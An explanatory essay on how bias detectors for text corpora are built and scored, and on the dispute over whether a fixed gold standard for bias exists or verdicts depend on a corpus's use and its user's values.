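# Judging bias in text corpora without a gold standard

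## What a bias detector does and why it needs agreed answers

A text corpus is a collection of texts gathered for study or for training language models, which learn from existing text how to produce more. A bias detector is software that labels, scores or describes texts or corpora for bias or discrimination. Developers usually test a detector by asking people to judge a sample of texts and counting how often the software gives the same judgments. This method assumes that the people roughly agree, but they often disagree about bias. Researchers dispute whether agreed answers are possible and, if they aren't, what a detector is useful for.

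### Who screens corpora, and why by machine

*taz2024full* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of 1.83 million articles from 1980 to 2024 from the *taz*, a left-leaning Berlin daily. The articles average 397 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), for a total of about 728 million. A person reading 250 tokens a minute for forty hours a week would need a little over 23 years to finish, and would have to remember the first decade's articles well enough to compare them with the last decade's.

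Historians and social scientists screen such archives to learn how a society wrote about its members. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders*, for example, compares the words near the names of female and male politicians in two decades of Kenya's *Daily Nation*.

Newsrooms and the groups that watch them have a more practical interest. The Canadian non-profit Informed Opinions went through 1,467 news stories and broadcast segments by hand and found that women supplied 29% of the quotes. It then worked with Simon Fraser University to build software that does the counting. *The Gender Gap Tracker* (Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software also found 29%, in about 613,000 articles from seven Canadian outlets over two years. The hand count had been close, but volunteers could not repeat it every day for every outlet.

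Developers of language models have the largest corpora and perhaps the most at stake, since a model can reproduce the stereotypes in its training text. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Detecting Gender Discrimination on Actor Level Using Linguistic Discourse Analysis* that developers should clean the text before training, because later fixes tend to hide a bias without removing it. They add that nobody can check corpora that large by hand.

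### Bias, discrimination and harm

Bias is a systematic departure from some standard, so a claim of bias is definite only when the speaker names the standard. For example, women make up about half of Canada's population, so the Canadian figure of 29% of quotes is a large shortfall by that standard. But Torabi Asr and colleagues note that men held 71% of the seats in the Canadian Parliament at the time, and against that standard there is no shortfall.

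Researchers often don't state the standard they use to judge bias. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. Some researchers used "racial bias" for the treatment of people mentioned in a text, as when software places African American names close to unpleasant words. Others used it for the treatment of people who write, as when software rates tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, call bias an essentially contested concept, meaning that people understand it in several ways, which vary with context and sometimes conflict.

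Discrimination is narrower. It means treating a person or group worse or better than a comparison group because of some feature, such as gender. Urchs and colleagues take their account of it from the linguist Martin Reisigl, whose definition has five parts. Urchs (2025), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination in Natural Language Processing*, her doctoral thesis, fits each of them to written text:

1. an offender, who is the author of the text;
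2. a victim, or a beneficiary if the treatment is favourable, who is a person mentioned in the text;
3. an act or process that disadvantages or favours, which in a text lies in how the author names and describes people;
4. a comparison group, which is the people of other genders in the same corpus;
5. a distinguishing feature on which the treatment rests, here gender.

One example from the thesis is an author who refers to Simone de Beauvoir merely as "Sartre's partner". If the same author introduces Sartre as a philosopher, the first four parts of the definition are visible in the text. The fifth is harder to establish, since the author may have written this way because Beauvoir was a woman or because the article was about Sartre, and the wording alone doesn't show which. Software can count how often authors name women by their relation to a man, but the "because" in the definition has to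 come from an inference about the count.

Definitions of discrimination also differ on intent. In 2024, Urchs and colleagues described discrimination as a more intentional act than bias, but Urchs writes in the thesis that discriminatory patterns in language need not be intentional. A detector could not establish intent by counting names and pronouns, but if discrimination does not require intent, a persistent difference in treatment might be enough to establish it.

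Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of harm from bias. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a social group, shows it in a less favourable light or ignores it. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly. A newspaper archive doesn't distribute resources, so any harm it does directly is representational. Allocational harm requires a further step, such as a company training a program on the archive and using that program to sort job applications. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) describes how biased language leads to systems that work worse for some groups, and how this in turn leads to the denial of a resource or opportunity.

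Researchers have seldom measured this path, though it is plausible. Of the 146 papers in the survey, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) reviewed tests of harmful output from language models and found none that directly measured an unfair distribution of resources.

### How developers build and score a detector

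Most detectors of media bias are classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts from examples that people have already sorted. The developer first chooses a definition of bias, and annotators apply it to a few hundred or a few thousand texts. Where annotators disagree about a text, the developer commonly keeps the majority label. The resulting labels are the gold standard, a set of answers that the developer accepts as correct. Applied Language Technology's *Evaluating language models*, a page from an online course, defines a gold standard as human-verified data that serves as a benchmark. The classifier learns from one part of the labelled texts, and the developer holds back the rest to test it.

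Three numbers usually sum up the test. Suppose the gold standard has 1,000 articles, 100 of them labeled "biased", and the detector flags 120 articles, 80 of them correctly.

- Accuracy is the share of all articles on which detector and gold standard agree. The detector is right on 80 biased articles and on 860 others, so its accuracy is 94%.
- Precision is the share of flagged articles that deserved the flag, here 80 out of 120, or 67%.
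- Recall is the share of biased articles that the detector found, here 80 out of 100, or 80%.

When bias is rare, accuracy overstates how well a detector works. A program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on these articles but have a recall of zero.

The procedure works well where careful readers would give the same answer. Torabi Asr and colleagues tested their software on 98 articles in which an experienced annotator had marked every quote and speaker and a second annotator had checked the work. Recall was 76.5% for men who were quoted and 64.6% for women. The software therefore missed a larger proportion of the women, and it put their share of the people quoted at 25%, while the annotators had found 27%. This error matters in a tool that measures gender gaps, and the researchers could find it because two people can check who is speaking in a sentence.

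Even on tasks simpler than judging whether an article is biased, gold-standard labels have what Titov, in lecture notes on language processing, calls "some tarnish", because annotators press the wrong button, forget a guideline or meet a case the guidelines don't cover. To gauge the problem, developers give the same texts to more than one annotator and measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how far the annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is kappa.

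Suppose that annotators A and B each label the same 100 articles, with this result:

| | B: biased | B: not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: biased | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A: not biased | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 70 articles, so observed agreement is 0.70. Some of that is luck. Each of them calls 35% of the articles biased, and two people who did so at random would both say "biased" on 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 of the articles and both say "not biased" on 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.545. Kappa compares what the annotators achieved above chance with the most they could have achieved:

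kappa = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.155 / 0.455 ≈ 0.34

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 is no better than chance.

If the developer treats B's labels as the gold standard, a detector that copies A on every article scores 70%, with precision and recall of 57% each, even though it perfectly reproduces a competent person's judgment. A detector that never flagged anything would score 65%. From the score alone, the developer cannot tell a bad detector from a good imitation of someone who disagrees with B. A third annotator would not solve this problem. The third vote would break the tie on all 30 disputed articles, but the resulting majority labels would look the same as the labels on which everyone had agreed.

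A kappa of 0.34 is a fair figure to use. For *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. Among people who rated the same article under the same definition, agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle scales and more than two raters. Agreement was highest for political bias, at 0.56. For gender bias it was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. The researchers recruited members of the public online, and a trained team might agree more.

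Changing the definition also changed the ratings. On the same 300 articles, participants whose definition concerned slanted word choice gave an average score of 3.77 for "linguistic bias", while those whose definition concerned demeaning labels gave 2.97. Wessel and colleagues also point to an earlier review of 115 datasets, most of which relied on varying and often unstated definitions. Two detectors could each score 90% on their own gold standards while detecting different things.

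### Sentences, documents and whole corpora

A verdict is a yes-or-no label for whether something is biased or discriminatory. The verdicts discussed so far apply to articles, but a verdict can also apply to a single sentence or an entire corpus, and an answer at one level may not hold at another.

Most annotators would presumably flag the sentence "They should all be killed". In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the sentence before it is "I launched experiments with a bug in them", which shows that it isn't a threat. Documents can be misread in a similar way. When Urchs and colleagues ran their software on a Fox News article about Hillary Clinton, it counted 26 mentions of her and 26 of Donald Trump. The equal counts look odd for an article about her, but they make sense because its subject is her criticism of Trump's supporters.

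The step from documents to a corpus is the largest. Rauh and colleagues observe that "He was a doctor" is harmless in itself, but a language model that makes nearly all its doctors male may do harm in aggregate. The same reasoning applies to a collection of articles. If 1,000 articles each quote one doctor and 900 of the doctors are men, an annotator could correctly label every sentence "not biased" and still miss the imbalance. Conversely, an annotator might flag every sentence in a corpus of crude insults, half aimed at women and half at men and equally harsh. Neither gender fares worse than the other, so on Reisigl's definition the corpus as a whole does not discriminate between them.

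Adding up the documents requires a decision about how to add. Habereder, Kneib and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News*, worked with the Canadian data, which had by then grown to about 3.5 million entries. They computed women's share of the quotes in each article and averaged those shares within each combination of topic, region and year. If one article has a single quote, from a woman, and another has one quote from a woman and nine from men, the average of the two shares is 55%. Pooling the quotes gives women 2 out of 11, or 18%, which is also correct.

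The choice of what to count also matters. A marker is a countable feature that may indicate unequal treatment, and an actor is a person mentioned in a text, together with all the names and pronouns that refer to them. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025), a follow-up to the work on the *taz*, summarizes 10,019 articles from 2023. Of the actors the software could classify, 43% were women, but women received 39% of the mentions and 38% of the direct quotes.

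The usual way to test a detector of biased corpora requires a gold standard, in this case a set of corpora with accepted labels. Annotators would have to judge collections too large for anyone to read in full, and decide beforehand which markers of bias count and how to combine them. Researchers take four positions on where the standard should come from.

Some hold that bias can be measured against a fixed standard, such as equal shares for women and men, so correct answers exist and a detector can find them. Urchs and colleagues hold that no universally accepted gold standard exists, because the verdict depends on the corpus's purpose and its user's values, so their software reports markers by gender and leaves the verdict to the user. Perspectivists hold that differing annotations can each be valid, and would record how many annotators chose each label instead of keeping only the majority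 label. Others hold that somebody has to choose a standard anyway, and that they should choose it openly, write it down and test the detector against it.

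## The case that bias can be measured against a fixed standard

The case for a fixed standard starts from counts, such as the finding that women supplied 29% of quotes in the Canadian news. How often a newspaper quotes women, or introduces them as somebody's wife, is a fact about the newspaper, and people with different politics can count it and get the same answer. If they also agree on what the figure should be, they can measure bias as the difference between the two figures.

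People who hold this view argue that low agreement among annotators does not prove that bias is subjective. Untrained people would also disagree about whether an X-ray shows a fracture, even though the presence of a fracture is a matter of fact. If trained annotators agree more than the public does, some of the disagreement comes from inexperience, and training can reduce it.

The practical argument is perhaps stronger. A developer who assembles training text has to keep or drop each document. Software that only describes the documents leaves that decision to somebody else, often somebody with less time and expertise, so a tool that never labels text as biased cannot protect anyone by itself. Letting each user pick the standard also invites abuse. A newspaper at 29% could choose the mostly male Canadian Parliament as its standard and declare itself fair, which it couldn't do if someone had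 set the standard before the count.

Senthil Kumar, Aravindan and Chakravarthi (2021) call for "a unified framework to measure and benchmark the bias" in *An Overview of Fairness in Data*. Developers have looked for such a standard in population statistics, the votes of trained annotators, and the corrections that editors make to one another's work.

### Comparison with a reference distribution

A reference distribution is the set of proportions with which somebody compares a corpus, such as equal shares for women and men, or the shares in a census. The user counts the groups in the corpus, chooses the reference and computes the distance between the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, use a standard measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

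divergence = sum over groups a of P(a) × log [P(a) / R(a)]

Here P(a) is the share of group a in the corpus and R(a) is its share in the reference. The divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more.

Counting also produces errors. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, counts the sentences in which an occupation appears together with a male or female word, and assumes that the word refers to the person with the job, so "He went to the doctor" counts as a male doctor. But a researcher can read a sample of sentences, estimate how often this assumption is wrong, and correct the counts.

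Choosing the reference is harder. Zhang and colleagues applied their formula to WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that tests whether software matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. WinoBias gives each of 40 occupations the same share of the sentences, 2.5%, so that none dominates the test. Zhang and colleagues took American labour statistics as their reference, in which teachers alone make up 6.9%. The divergence came to 0.16, but it would have been zero if they had used equal shares as the reference. They call the result a significant bias, although they add that the even spread is deliberate and useful for a controlled test.

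### Word-embedding association tests

Counts of single words can miss a stereotype spread thinly across many words. From about 2016, researchers looked for such stereotypes in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a corpus. The numbers define a direction in space, and words that occur in similar contexts point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two words' directions is close to 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the words are unrelated.

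*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) turned this into the Word Embedding Association Test. (*Science* published a revised version in 2017.) The test is modelled on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair one kind of word with another. The software version needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. In one of the paper's tests, X is eight male names, Y is eight female names, A is eight career words such as "salary", and B is eight family words such as "wedding". The calculation has three steps.

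1. For each name w, take its average cosine with the career words and subtract its average cosine with the family words:

   s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

2. Compare the male names with the female names, and divide by the spread of the scores:

   d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / [standard deviation of s over X and Y together]

3. Divide the sixteen names into two groups of eight in every possible way and see how often a division gives a larger difference than the real one. If this seldom happens, chance is an unlikely explanation.

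Suppose the male names average +0.10 and the female names −0.08, and the standard deviation over all sixteen names is 0.10. Then d is 0.18 / 0.10 = 1.8. The highest possible value is 2, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large.

On an embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text, the career test gave an effect size of 1.81. European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues then scored 50 occupations by how much closer each was to female words than to male ones. The scores correlated at 0.90 with women's share of those jobs in the United States in 2015.

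*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg et al., 2018) extended the comparison over time. In an embedding of Google News articles, women's share of an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in its gender score, and occupations with equal numbers of women and men scored close to zero. The relationship was weaker in separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990, and in some decades women's share accounted for little more than a tenth of the variation. But the relationship was fairly stable, with a given score corresponding to roughly the same share of women in every decade.

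These findings encouraged the idea that an embedding could be used as a measuring instrument, since its scores matched figures that statisticians had collected independently. But if the language about nurses is tilted towards women because most nurses are women, the score might show either a bias or an accurate description. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) explains that in an unbiased embedding each concept would be equally associated with both groups, so any tilt counts as bias. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, by contrast, checks its results against American employment figures for 2022 and calls those figures "ground-truth", so by its standard a tilt that matches the workforce is correct.

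One result from Garg and colleagues holds whether the standard is equal shares of women and men or their actual shares of the workforce. In every historical decade they studied, even occupations with as many women as men lay closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The two standards are the same for such an occupation, so the tilt towards men is a bias by either one. This is about the best evidence the method offers for a fixed standard, though it covers only the cases where the candidate standards agree.

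Caliskan-Islam and colleagues did not claim that their test could pick out the associations that matter. It uses the same formula for names as for flowers and insects, where it finds a large effect (1.50) in favor of flowers. The researchers describe some associations as morally neutral, some as problematic and some as true, and they write that prejudice is "identifiable only by its negative consequences". Showing that the scores predict such consequences would require separate evidence.

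Later work found that some bias scores depend partly on how often a word appears. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, shuffled the words of a corpus at random, which destroys any real association between them. Two common kinds of embedding still tended to show a male bias for frequent words. A simpler measure, based on how often two words occur together, did not clearly depend on frequency, although it showed a slight male bias throughout.

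In many language models, nearly all words point in similar directions, so the cosine no longer separates related words from unrelated ones. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the average cosine between two random samples was 0.997. To correct for this, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, spread the directions out evenly and reran the ten original tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 10 gained statistical significance and 12 lost it, eight of them from tests of racial bias. In GPT-2, the association of mathematics with men changed sign, from −0.58 to +0.69, though neither value is necessarily significant. The career test changed much less, falling from 1.72 to 1.63 in one older embedding.

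A defender can fairly call this ordinary progress, since early thermometers had faults too. Ono and colleagues checked their repair against an independent measure, people's ratings of word similarity. The repair raised the correlation between those ratings and GPT-2's cosines from 0.26 to 0.62. But a developer who had relied on the uncorrected scores could have wrongly passed or wrongly failed a corpus. Association tests are still in use. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, ran them on Hindi text for bias by caste, gender, race, region and religion, using its own hand-compiled word lists.

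### Classifiers trained on expert labels

Population statistics can't settle whether a sentence's wording is slanted, so developers usually use human judgments as the standard. The most direct attempt to show that experts agree in these judgments is a dataset called BABE ("Bias Annotations By Experts"). Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, collected 3,700 sentences on controversial topics from 14 American news outlets. An earlier project had already asked online crowd workers to judge 1,700 of these sentences. Spinde concluded from that project, in *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021), that crowd workers struggle with the concept of media bias even with detailed instructions.

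The experts were master's students from the top fifth of their programmes. They worked from long guidelines, and for the first three weeks they had to hand in their labels before a weekly meeting to discuss them. The researchers kept only the labels that the annotator could explain, and dropped all of one annotator's work. The labelling cost about €10,000.

Eight of these annotators labelled the same 1,700 sentences as the crowd:

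| | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on bias (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Sentences with the majority label "biased" | 44% | 60% |
| Sentences with no majority | 9% | 9% |
| Words marked as biased | 1,530 | 3,283 |

The experts agreed with each other more than the crowd did, as defenders of a fixed standard would predict, but 0.39 is still low. Wessel and colleagues obtained the same figure from members of the public who rated whole articles under a shared definition. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the match gives little support to the idea that training eliminates the disagreement. The two panels also differed on at least 16% of the sentences (about 270), where the crowd's majority label was "biased" and the experts' was not.

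It is also unclear whether the higher agreement means that annotators who study the same guidelines and discuss their labels every week get better at seeing bias, or that they learn to apply one particular definition of it. Spinde and colleagues say they cannot guarantee a fully neutral expert and only assume that experts can largely set their politics aside. This may not matter much to a defender of a fixed standard, since measurement needs a shared definition, but the standard then comes from the guidelines that the experts apply.

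Software has become good at reproducing the experts' majority label. The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall; a detector with 67% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.73. The best of the original BABE classifiers reached 0.804. The model introduced in *To Bias or Not to Bias* (2025) beat an earlier specialised system, and *HierBias* (2026) reports 0.831 for that model and 0.853 for its own. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives 0.85 for a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, after training on BABE. Models not trained on BABE scored between 0.49 and 0.63, and some did no better than chance. These models were small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about the latest systems, but the gap suggests that they had to learn BABE's notion of bias from its labels.

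The progress is smaller than it looks, because RoBERTa's scores differ between test set-ups by more than the best score has risen since BABE appeared. RoBERTa scored 0.799 in the original BABE tests, 0.763 in the comparison in *HierBias* and 0.85 in the late 2026 work. Scores also fall when the sentences come from outside BABE. The 2025 model that scored 0.831 on BABE scored 0.738 on BASIL, a collection of news articles that other annotators labelled.

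### UnBias-Plus, a current detector

*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit that the Vector Institute in Toronto released in June 2026. The user pastes in a text, and a language model trained for the task classifies it as biased or unbiased. The model then marks each biased phrase with the type of bias, a severity score, an explanation and a neutral replacement, and rewrites the whole text. Users can choose between two models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

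Radwan and colleagues tested both on 350 sentences from BABE, half of them labelled "biased". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, graded most of the output, and the rest of the scores came from automatic measures.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed from biased sentences | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Share of biased words found | 85% | 71% |
| Recognising unbiased sentences (mean grade, top grade 5) | 3.44 | 4.16 |
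| Invented content | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The smaller model finds more of the biased words but also raises more false alarms. Radwan and colleagues advise users to pick whichever model suits their work, so even with a tool that labels text as biased, the user has to decide how readily it should apply that label. The test also uses two standards, the students' labels and another language model's grades, and nobody has shown that the grades are a good guide to the labels. Radwan and colleagues recommend the toolkit as an assistant for human reviewers and not "as a final authority on neutrality or fairness", because different communities can read the same phrase differently.

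### Ranking texts by comparison

Labels are difficult to apply partly because they require a cutoff. Two readers may agree that one article is more slanted than another and still disagree about whether either should be called "biased". Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023) argue in *It's All Relative* that the cutoff is subjective, especially for long documents, and varies by topic. A "biased" encyclopedia article on chemistry may well contain fewer opinions than an "unbiased" one on abortion. They therefore built a model that only predicts which of two texts is more biased, a task on which earlier studies had found that people agree more.

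Suresh and colleagues took their examples from Wikipedia, which requires its articles to take a neutral point of view. When an editor corrects a breach of this policy, the version before the edit is presumably more biased than the version after it. The researchers collected about 896,000 such pairs of versions by searching the editors' comments. They read 100 of the edits and judged that 82 had reduced bias and the other 18 had not made it worse.

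The model gives each text i a score s(i). The probability that text i is more biased than text j is

P(i more biased than j) = e^s(i) / (e^s(i) + e^s(j))

The probability is 0.73 whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101, because only the difference between them counts. The scale therefore has no zero point at which bias begins, and nobody has to choose one for the model to learn from the pairs.

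Each word in a text contributes to its score by an amount that depends on the topic. "Poorly" adds about ten times as much in an article on a baseball player as in one on hydrogen storage, where it describes how something burns. Training adjusts these amounts to maximize the probability the model gives to the editors' actual corrections.

The best version of the model picked the more biased text in 77.6% of new pairs. Counting words from Wikipedia's list of suspect expressions was right in 63.4%. One of the researchers judged 100 pairs by hand and got 74% right, with a margin of error of almost nine points. The model is therefore roughly as good as a careful person at guessing what a Wikipedia editor would change.

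Suresh and colleagues then scored three kinds of text:

- **Wikipedia.** Articles on controversial subjects became less biased for about ten years after their creation and then levelled off.
- **News.** Within the same story, outlets of the political centre scored lower than those of the left or right, and the Reuters news agency scored lowest. The *Washington Examiner* also scored low, although a ratings company places it right of centre. When the researchers read its articles, they found that its slant lay in which views it covered, which a model of word choice can't detect.
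- **Law.** Legal texts scored lowest of the three kinds. Amendments that members of the European Parliament proposed averaged 11.8, against 9.7 for the original drafts, and amendments with an accepted edit scored slightly lower than those with a rejected one.

These results are plausible, but the model trained only on versions of the same article. Comparing a law with a news report is a very different task, and no editor's corrections exist to check such a comparison. Among Wikipedia's articles on politics and economics, those on patriotism and genocide denial were near the top of the scale and the one on the National Rifle Association near the bottom. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to some topics being more subjective than others, but it could also mean that the score partly measures an article's topic.

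Ranking works well for an editor who has time to fix 100 articles and wants the worst ones, because the time available sets the cutoff. It is less useful to a developer who must decide whether any of the articles are fit for training a model. The ranking also still depends on a standard, Wikipedia's neutrality policy as its editors interpret it, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits this standard.

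### One corpus, three references

Suppose that 30% of the engineers mentioned in a corpus are women. Everyone accepts the count, and the software has made no mistakes. The result then depends on the reference:

| Reference | Women's share in the reference | Difference | Divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −20 points | 0.082 | biased against women |
| One country's workforce | 30% | 0 | 0 | unbiased |
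| Another country's workforce | 20% | +10 points | 0.028 | tilted towards women |

More data would make the share more precise, but it would not settle whether to use the 50%, 30% or 20% row. With 100 engineers in the corpus, the margin of error around a share of 30% is about 9 percentage points. With 10,000, it is about 1 point.

The corpus's own average is the most promising reference inside the data. If women are 40% of all the people mentioned but 30% of the engineers, the corpus associates engineering with men, and we don't need a census to show it. The measure based on word co-occurrence works this way. But a corpus in which women are 10% of the engineers and 10% of everybody else would pass this test. Someone has to decide that the internal comparison is the one that matters, and a person who cares about women's overall visibility would decide differently.

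Comparing a corpus with the actual workforce still requires choosing which workforce to use. The share of women among engineers mentioned in German news from 1980 to 2024 could be compared with their share among German engineers in each year, among those in 2024, or among the senior engineers whom journalists tend to interview. A schoolbook publisher might reject all three because it believes children should see as many women as men in the job.

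Defenders of a fixed standard can accept all of this and reply that other sciences also rely on conventions. Measuring mountains from sea level is a convention, but their heights are still not a matter of opinion. The European Union's statisticians count people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median, a threshold that can't be derived from the income data. Once people agree on a convention, anyone can check whether a claim is correct under it. Engineers measuring bias could likewise take their convention from a written policy or a law.

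Changing the reference for bias can reverse the ranking of two corpora, whereas moving sea level changes every height by the same amount and leaves the tallest mountain the tallest. Suppose women make up 30% of the engineers in the first corpus and 60% in a second. Measured against equal shares, the first is 20 points off and the second is 10 points off, so the first is more biased. Measured against a workforce that is 30% women, the first matches exactly and the second is 30 points off, so the second is more biased. Ranking corpora in pairs therefore still requires a reference, even though it doesn't require a threshold.

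Bias could be measured as poverty is, against a stated standard. A poverty line tied to each country's median income and one fixed at the price of basic goods can rank two countries in opposite orders, so economists say which line they used. A bias detector could likewise report that a corpus is "biased relative to equal shares", a claim that is either true or false and that software can judge correctly. But naming the standard doesn't give people who prefer another one a reason to accept it, and researchers have not yet agreed on a standard.

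## The case that the answer depends on the use and on the user's values

Urchs and colleagues treat the lack of an agreed standard as a reason for developers not to give verdicts at all. They argue this briefly in the limitations and ethics sections of their 2025 paper on the *taz*. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A verdict on a corpus requires a concrete standard. People can define discrimination in the abstract, but a developer has to build particular values and definitions into the software.
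2. Which standard is right depends on what the corpus is for.
3. It also depends on the user's values. These differ, and no gold standard exists that everyone accepts.
4. The developer knows neither the users' purposes nor their values.
5. Therefore the developer cannot decide for all users whether a corpus is biased or discriminatory.

So the software outputs only a discrimination report, which summarizes markers by group without giving a verdict. Each user decides from the report whether the corpus needs to change.

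They also make a stronger claim that doesn't follow. They call the detection of bias "inherently subjective, as no universally accepted gold standard exists", but people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, as geologists once did about the age of the Earth. If a correct standard of fairness exists, the third premise is false as it stands, because the correct standard would not depend on a user's values. A weaker premise would still hold, namely that users disagree about the standard and the developer cannot show them which one is right. A developer might then give a correct verdict but be unable to justify it to everyone, which is still a fair reason to publish a report instead.

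### Unknown uses and differing values

The argument contains two separate reasons against a general verdict, and either would be enough without the other.

Suppose all users share the same values but the developer doesn't know how they will use the data. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) describes a self-driving car that learns only from data collected in Pittsburgh. If the manufacturer plans to sell the car throughout the United States, the data are biased, because they reflect one city's driving customs. If the car will only drive in Pittsburgh, the same data may have no bias. The two cases differ only in the population that the data should represent.

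Whether the *taz* corpus is biased also depends on its use. It is close to a full record for someone studying the *taz*, but it leans left as a sample of the German press. Urchs and colleagues used the *taz* because no other German newspaper gave them free access to its archive. Even a historian of the *taz* has to be careful with some periods. The corpus has at most four articles a year before 1986, peaks at 73,002 in 2004 and thins out after 2007, possibly because the newspaper put more articles behind a paywall.

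Not knowing how a corpus will be used is a better reason to withhold the verdict "biased" than the verdict "discriminatory". On Reisigl's definition of discrimination, the comparison group is the people of other genders in the same corpus, and that group is the same for every user. A historian of sexism and a chatbot developer could agree that a set of articles discriminates against women, even if the historian would keep the articles and the developer might delete them.

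People who use a corpus for the same purpose can still judge it differently because their values differ. Suppose two news agencies want a model that drafts profiles of politicians. One wants the drafts to reflect who holds office today, and the other wants women and men to appear equally often. A corpus in which 35% of the politicians are women could suit the first agency but not the second. In her thesis, Urchs describes these as two established approaches to fairness, the first of which is called bias-preserving and tries to reflect the world accurately without adding distortions. The second, called bias-transforming, corrects for injustices in the world, for example by adjusting a woman's income upwards in a loan application to offset unequal pay. Correcting for injustices requires a picture of what a just world would look like, and Urchs thinks it unrealistic to expect one picture to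 satisfy people of different cultures and backgrounds.

A critic therefore has to answer both the argument about use and the argument about values. A licence that restricted the corpus to one use would not settle the disagreement about values. Even if everyone shared the same values, the developer would still need to know which population the corpus should represent.

Urchs gives verdicts when both questions have answers. Another study in the thesis examines how search engines and publication databases present female and male professors. The use was clear, and the researchers chose a bias-preserving standard, using the professors' own university profiles as the baseline. They found no overt discrimination by the algorithms but some smaller imbalances, such as more search results for male professors.

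### Bias as departure from a standard

Danks and London support the first premise most clearly. They too define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. In the American figures they cite, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are biased relative to the population, but whether either is morally biased depends on a moral standard and on how people enter the profession.

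Sometimes meeting one standard means violating another. Danks and London imagine a program that will help to allocate healthcare. If the present allocation is unjust, a developer might deliberately train the program on data that don't match the present population, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. They conclude that calling something biased is uninformative unless one also says which standard it departs from and whether that departure is objectionable.

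The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a similar account in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. The departure can be blameless, as when a biased coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, or a reason for criticism, as when a referee departs from a norm of impartiality by favouring one team.

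The reviewer objects that some systematic departures are not biases. A basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and applies it wrongly to both teams, equally often, is incompetent but doesn't favour anyone. A newspaper that misspells everybody's name departs from a norm without being biased against any group. Kelly replies to such examples that he wants to capture what is theoretically important about bias, even if the result differs from ordinary usage at the margins. The problem hardly arises for discrimination, since Reisigl's definition already requires a comparison between groups.

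Kelly's account supports the first premise, but it does not make the right standard depend on the user. He thinks that the norms behind serious accusations of bias are genuine, so a user who rejected impartiality would be wrong. This would be hard to establish in a dispute. Kelly argues that when people who disagree about a political question accuse each other of bias, the one who is unbiased may be in a stronger position. The reviewer replies with the example of a man who has a reliable inner compass but no evidence that he has one. He points north every time while blindfolded, but he is no more rational in trusting his answer than somebody who guesses right. A developer who had the correct standard but could not show that it was correct would be in much the same position.

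Philosophers also dispute whether "bias" can be a neutral word. Danks and London use it neutrally, and Kelly allows a neutral sense, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing such a sense. If Berker is right, a developer who labels a statistical gap "bias" also criticises it, intentionally or not. This is a reason to publish the figures without the label, though the name "discrimination report" is not quite neutral either.

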